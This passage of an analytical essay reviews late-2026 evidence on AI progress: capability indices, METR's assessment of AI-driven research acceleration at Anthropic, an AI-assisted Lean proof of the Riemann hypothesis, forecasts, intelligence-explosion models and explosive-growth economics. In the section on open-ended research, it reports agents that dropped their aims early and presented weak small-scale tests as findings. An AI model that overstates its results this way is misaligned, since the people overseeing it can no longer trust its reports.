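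GPT-4 scores about 126 on this index, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 150. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 166. Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra fits this rate, so the index shows one acceleration in 2024 and steady progress since.

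Steady progress on this scale is still very fast. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, close to other recent estimates.

Progress inside Anthropic seems to have accelerated again. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on its own version of the index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the rate rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year, though METR's estimates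 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

These findings can be consistent with Epoch's steady trend. METR counted models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would raise the company's growth rate without raising the industry's best score.

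METR also had doubts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from using it to speed up their own work.

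### New results in mathematics

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure performance on tasks that people have already solved. Unsolved problems in mathematics can test whether AI can also discover something new.

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult math problems with answers that a computer can check. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems in the hardest tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By then, Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the hardest tier with a corrected set of 43. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large rise. A high score is evidence of skill but not of discovery, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

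The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October are closer to discovery because they address open problems. They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress, since open problems range from minor to central.

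Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a central hypothesis in mathematics, in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from a family of well-understood "trivial" zeros. If so, the primes are spread along the number line as evenly as possible.

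On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem written in the code follows from the axioms. People still have to check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, that no step is missing, and that the author hasn't added an extra assumption. Hindustan Times expected the checks to take weeks.

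They took about a day. The communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof on November 21, according to Mint (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge proved exactly the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so he had not reworded it into an easier problem.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files himself. He found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also ran independent checking programs, one of which accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. That program comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been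 Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The result could be wrong only if several programs by different people shared the same flaw.

The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians extend the hypothesis. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming a generalized version, so the new proof may settle some of those too.

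Alpöge said he set the direction. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, a step that International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had contributed.

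Nobody has yet written a proof that people can read. Claude's draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge says he will publish a proper version once he understands the argument. Until someone explains it, other mathematicians will find it hard to use its ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he had used.

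I think this is the best evidence so far that AI can contribute to major discoveries. Anyone can check the proof without trusting Anthropic. The evidence about who did what is weaker, because it comes from one Anthropic employee. It's also unclear how many other famous problems Claude has attempted without success.

### Where no machine can check the answer

Mathematics and programming suit AI partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Identifying good answers is quick and cheap when a program can check them, but much harder for judgements whose results may take years to appear.

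METR's November update included tasks that require this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress is uneven even among fields with automatic checks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

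The Riemann proof suggests that the divide isn't absolute. Lean could reject a faulty step but couldn't identify which ideas were worth trying, so Claude must have had some sense of what was promising, although Alpöge supplied some of that judgement. An AI can also easily discard a thousand bad ideas in mathematics, whereas a drug company can't run a thousand clinical trials to find one good drug.

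In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's original tasks were too unlike real work to support any conclusion about jobs or catastrophes. The tasks involved no cooperation, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. METR has acknowledged these differences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group of METR's peers.

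Naam has the best evidence on how much this matters. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at the tasks their employees give it. The AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Capabilities Index were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

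Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who already knows the work may be up to ten times faster. If specialists are ten times faster, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold.

A constant gap would also leave AI's real-world horizon only about 20 months behind the test estimates, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, if each doubling takes four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the usual trend predicts. If this continues, the tests will become a steadily worse guide to what AI can do at work, but four months is too short to establish a trend.

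### What forecasters predict

Forecasters disagree about when AI will match or surpass people, partly because they are forecasting different achievements. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work.

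Metaculus asks when AI will reach two milestones. "Weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play a difficult video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car, so its date depends on progress in robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

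| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Median or stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
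| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 50 percent by 2047 |

The Institute's panel is more cautious than its dates suggest, because those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median member gives that an 80 percent chance. For the experts, this implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

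Only the AI Futures Project made its forecast after METR's report on Anthropic. Its *AI 2027* had described an intelligence explosion in 2027, but in December 2025 the project's members had pushed back their forecast for fully automated coding by about three years, mainly because they now expected less help from AI along the way. By August 2026, Eli Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it a 50 percent chance before 2029.

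That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they no longer relied on time horizons alone. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and then extrapolate the gain. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain once makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

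The forecasters brought their dates forward again after METR's report. The report suggested that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4 percent chance, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

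Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, thinks some people overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on a graph. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But she also wanted much more and better evidence made public. Their caution seems right to me, because a forecast that shifts by three years after one heavily redacted report could easily shift back.

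### How earlier forecasts fared

Many experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Zvi, METR's team also had not expected to find a large acceleration at Anthropic.

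*AI 2027* has a mixed record. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research sooner than the scenario predicted. But the scenario also predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can handle tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, about one working week. For the tasks that companies give their AI, Naam finds the scenario's figures more than 100 times too high.

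AI can do much less on its own than the scenario predicted, yet METR estimates that it has sped up research more than predicted. These findings are hard to reconcile. AI may help most as an assistant, which is how Anthropic's researchers told METR they mainly use it, or METR's estimate may be too high. The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on which explanation is correct, because a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without the people it now assists.

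## Whether AI research can become self-accelerating

When AI helps people build better AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much each improvement helps and how much harder the remaining problems get. Researchers often describe this balance with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent r determines what happens in the long run. Doubling ability doubles the rate of progress when r is 1, less than doubles it when r is below 1, and more than doubles it when r is above 1.

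The table shows how ability grows if it starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| Value of r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

With r at 0.5, ability keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. With r at 1, growth is exponential. With r at 1.5, growth is singular in the strict sense, meaning that ability passes every finite level before the fourth year ends. The three paths are hard to tell apart at first, because after one year the highest is only 14 percent above the lowest, and few measurements of AI ability are precise enough to detect that difference.

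People can use such an equation without believing that anything will become infinite. An equation with r above 1 could describe AI progress for a few years and then stop being accurate when some limit slowed that progress, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many estimates of r build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

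dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

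If the number of researchers never changed, r would be 1 − β, which is less than 1, and progress would keep slowing down. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially only because the population had too. AI changes this result because it can supply the researchers itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power a company owns. The company's AI workforce is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

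dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, for example, r is 1.3. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8, and growth slows down even though AI does all the research. I. J. Good left this condition out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that A in this derivation measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since real systems could also become cleverer. But the derivation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough copies of today's AI could do any research task.

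### How generation time limits the explosion

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A company designs a model, trains it and uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether singular growth is possible.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of self-accelerating research in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the computers' speed has doubled infinitely many times.

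If every turn of the loop takes six months, however clever the AI becomes, only eight turns fit into four years. Even if ability rose by its own square each time, from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, it would still be finite after eight turns, at about 10^52. Singular growth is impossible under this assumption, whatever the size of the steps, because a finite number of finite steps always adds up to a finite total.

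By Ord's theorem, growth in steps is singular exactly when it meets two conditions. Over infinitely many turns of the loop, the generation times must add up to a finite total, and ability must eventually pass every level. Shrinking generation times aren't enough. If the turns took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the times would approach zero but their sum would grow without limit, so the loop could not complete infinitely many turns by any date. The times have to shrink slightly faster than that. Ability could rise by the same amount on every turn, provided that the turns sped up as they do in Solomonoff's example.

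Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades. AI may shorten all these times, but each probably has some minimum.

A minimum generation time would still allow extremely fast growth. Suppose Solomonoff's doublings speed up as before but can't take less than a month and a half. They would reach that limit after nearly four years, and computers would then become 256 times faster every year. Ord expects a similar pattern for AI if each turn of the loop multiplies ability by a constant factor. Growth would be faster than exponential while generation times fell, become steeply exponential once they stopped falling, and level off as the technology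 approached its limits.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without being singular. If an AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and this pattern continued, its ability would remain finite at every date. The equation dA/dt = kA^r doesn't allow such growth, because any r above 1 makes A infinite within a finite time. Other equations allow it even without steps, including the one behind the double exponential curve that Kurzweil prefers. Once the steps are included, Ord considers such growth the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop.

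The choice of scale can also make growth look faster or slower than it is. In arguing against the singularity, David Thorstad notes that chess programs have improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Singular growth is singular on either scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite.

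A few years of data can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels of ability that no AI system has reached. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Multiplying the links in a loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. This is a more modest question than whether growth is singular. They call such progress a self-sustaining acceleration and test for it by dividing the feedback loop into links.

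The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement directly, usually by using up the easier ideas, and indirectly, by making AI more capable of finding further improvements. They multiply the elasticities of the links in the indirect effect to get its strength, then add the direct effect. Progress accelerates if the total is more than 1.

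Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.4 percent. It also makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate by another 0.4 percent. The effect through capability is therefore 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which brings the total to 1.2. This total is the exponent r in the first equation, measured at one moment. If a shortage of human reviewers halved the benefit of more capable AI, the effect through capability would fall to 0.4, the total would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow down.

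Because the effects of the links multiply, a single weak link can stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could run short, including human judgement, data and the computing power that companies use for experiments. As AI labour becomes plentiful, the inputs that remain scarce matter more, so an acceleration that exists today could end next year.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. AI research could accelerate itself with narrow ability alone. An AI company could build systems that excel at reducing the cost of training and use them to reduce it further, even if those systems remained mediocre at running a business or diagnosing a patient. They think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer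 can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster. Progress in mathematics and programming might speed up as well. Narrow systems could also discover something with broad uses, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would look rapid for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI's uneven abilities make spurts likely.

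### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from three numbers, which must multiply to more than 1.

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning they need about a third as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

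The second number is how strongly AI ability responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 6.5, using Epoch's Capabilities Index and data on computing power. The last number is how much research effort rises for each extra point on the index, and it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Nobody has measured well how much each point adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If they were right, each point added about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

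Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They consider this calculation very rough, and small changes to it reverse the result. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort grew no faster than they assume, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But they think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2 to 4 percent a point.

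An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the effect has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so an average below the threshold is weak evidence about the next year or two.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether more copies of an AI can make up for what it can't do. Under the simple version of Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

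In his model both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, tasks that people still have to do hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. The two conditions are:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ (mu) percent. σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, describes how easily some research tasks can replace others. The condition on efficiency generalizes the earlier condition, λ > β.

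Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability and published studies of algorithms to estimate efficiency. He expresses each as a return that has to be greater than 1 for an explosion to occur. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion.

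The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for training and experiments, and shortages there could stop an explosion that the model allows. The 49 percent figure is therefore not a full estimate of whether an explosion will happen, nor is it the chance of one in any particular year. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of progress in efficiency matters most. None of the runs in the slowest fifth by this measure produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

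### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI companies need computing power to test new algorithms. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the answer depends on whether researchers can easily make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. If they can, the condition for an explosion is again λ > β. If they can't, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

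One study of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 examined whether computing power and researchers are good substitutes for each other. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more computing power for each employee.

When pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies increased computing power per employee by about 2.6 percent, which makes computing power and employees strong substitutes. But the largest models also grew enormously, so a test on a model of nearly that size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such tests a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate fell from 2.6 to −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable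 from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

Which version is right can't be determined from the 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of what the company used for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments never changed. It may also be far from the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

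Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider two obstacles of this kind, the computing power that experiments require and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. They argue that AI could get around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run more experiments as its algorithms improved. Training could get faster in the same way, which would shorten the generation time. Ord agrees that this could speed up the loop but expects training times to reach a minimum.

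Whether reducing the compute per experiment solves the problem depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a test on a model of today's size remains informative, each improvement in algorithms allows more tests. If the tested models have to grow along with the largest ones, the advantage disappears, because a company that can train more efficiently will also train a more capable model. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite supports the second possibility. It found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This may be because companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on small models.

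AI could also reduce the need for large tests by getting more out of small ones. If researchers can predict how a method will perform from a test one-thousandth of the full size, the computing power for one full test is enough for a thousand small ones. This might prevent the bottleneck, but only if the ability to predict from small tests kept improving.

I think the bottleneck is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of an explosion, but the evidence is too weak to rule one out. Companies could produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

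### What the companies report

Anthropic has published many figures about AI's role in its research, most of which outsiders can't check. It says Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's code, and that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a company can produce more code without making more discoveries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. That makes review a weak link, a task that limits total output because other tasks can't replace it.

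Anthropic's index of its own research and development, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring who does the research. According to the index, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The index is mainly relevant to Tadepalli's capability condition, since it shows which tasks AI can take on. It doesn't show how much this speeds up research, and Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

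METR investigated two months later, relying on the company's data, and found something close to a doubling, most of which it attributed to AI. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself. AI could have sped up research once, by taking over routine programming, without making each later improvement come sooner than the last. A self-sustaining acceleration would also have to continue with a fixed number of chips and researchers, and no leading company has tried holding those fixed.

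According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered it unlikely in its June report that progress would stall, because its curves had not flattened so far. This is weak evidence that progress will continue, since an S-curve doesn't flatten at first either.

OpenAI's main claim came on September 6, when it said that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements itself. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

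OpenAI also reported a figure of 3.1 workdays, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. In July the company said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this contribution.

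OpenAI's most informative figure may be that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. This suggests that its researchers find the agents valuable. It also means that research effort may be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Unless algorithms improved correspondingly faster, the return to research would be less than 1, and the loop would be weaker than they calculated.

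Ramez Naam found that the real-world time horizon of OpenAI's agents grew slowly between June and October, which also suggests diminishing returns. If the company spent far more on its agents in those months and their abilities at work hardly changed, returns were diminishing. But staff may also have started giving the agents harder tasks.

METR found more direct evidence of diminishing returns in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which programmers around the world compete. They found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so the agents might have gone further with a better set-up.

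### An independent test of research judgement

None of these figures show whether AI can manage a research project without people directing it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the two case studies behind Narayanan and Kapoor's view that agents can't yet do open-ended research. For each unpublished paper, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then reviewed the agent's result as they would for a leading conference.

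The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. They also had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

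The study covers only two papers, which is a larger weakness than possible bias among its reviewers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but the AI reviews had raised many of the same problems, so bias is unlikely to explain the result. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

Anthropic has more favourable evidence about judgement. It compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Both results could be right, because an AI may be good at choosing the next step in a project that people have planned but bad at noticing that the whole plan has failed.

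The table sets out who produced each piece of evidence and which part of the models it informs.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's code | Anthropic, about itself | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Claude leads 26 percent of research and development | Anthropic, rated by its own models | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Staff are about four times as productive | Anthropic, from staff estimates | Research effort gained from more capable AI |
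| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI, about itself | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Share of research computing for AI programming grew a hundredfold | OpenAI, about itself | Growth of research effort |
| OpenAI's agents improved slowly at real work | Naam, from OpenAI's data | Return to research |
| Agents stopped improving after a few thousand dollars | METR, one run | Returns to more AI labour |
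| Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's data | Strength of the whole loop, with chips and staff still growing |
| Reviewers rejected both AI-written papers | Kirgis and colleagues | Share of tasks only people can do |

Of these sources, only METR's experiment and the study by Kirgis and colleagues don't depend on company data, and both found limits that the companies' figures don't show. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those papers succeed, sceptics will lose some of their best evidence that AI research still needs human judgement.

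## Whether rapid AI progress produces rapid economic growth

Even if AI research starts to accelerate itself, the wider economy might not speed up too, because most of it is other kinds of work. Output per person in the United States grows by about 2 percent a year, which doubles it in 35 years. Some economists think AI could bring explosive growth, which they usually define as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in less than three years.

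### How machines that replace workers could speed up growth

The case for explosive growth is based on long-run economic history. For most of history, the food people could produce limited the population. Better techniques fed more people, and more people came up with more techniques, so growth gradually sped up. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this process in 1993. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have smaller families, so extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restore the loop, because a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers.

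Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the argument into a short equation for an economy in which AI can do people's work:

Y = AK^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output, as when a company builds a second factory identical to the first. But a larger economy also does more research, and every factory can use the same new idea. By one estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find in the US economy, doubling research spending eventually raises A by about 25 percent. Doubling both machines and research therefore eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, and the extra output pays for more machines and research.

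Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, and it is singular in the strict sense while the equation holds. This result follows from any β above 0.68, not just from 1, so doubling the machines has to raise output by only about 60 percent. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, belongs to the same family.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose the economy saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in AI workers and other machines. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

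c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

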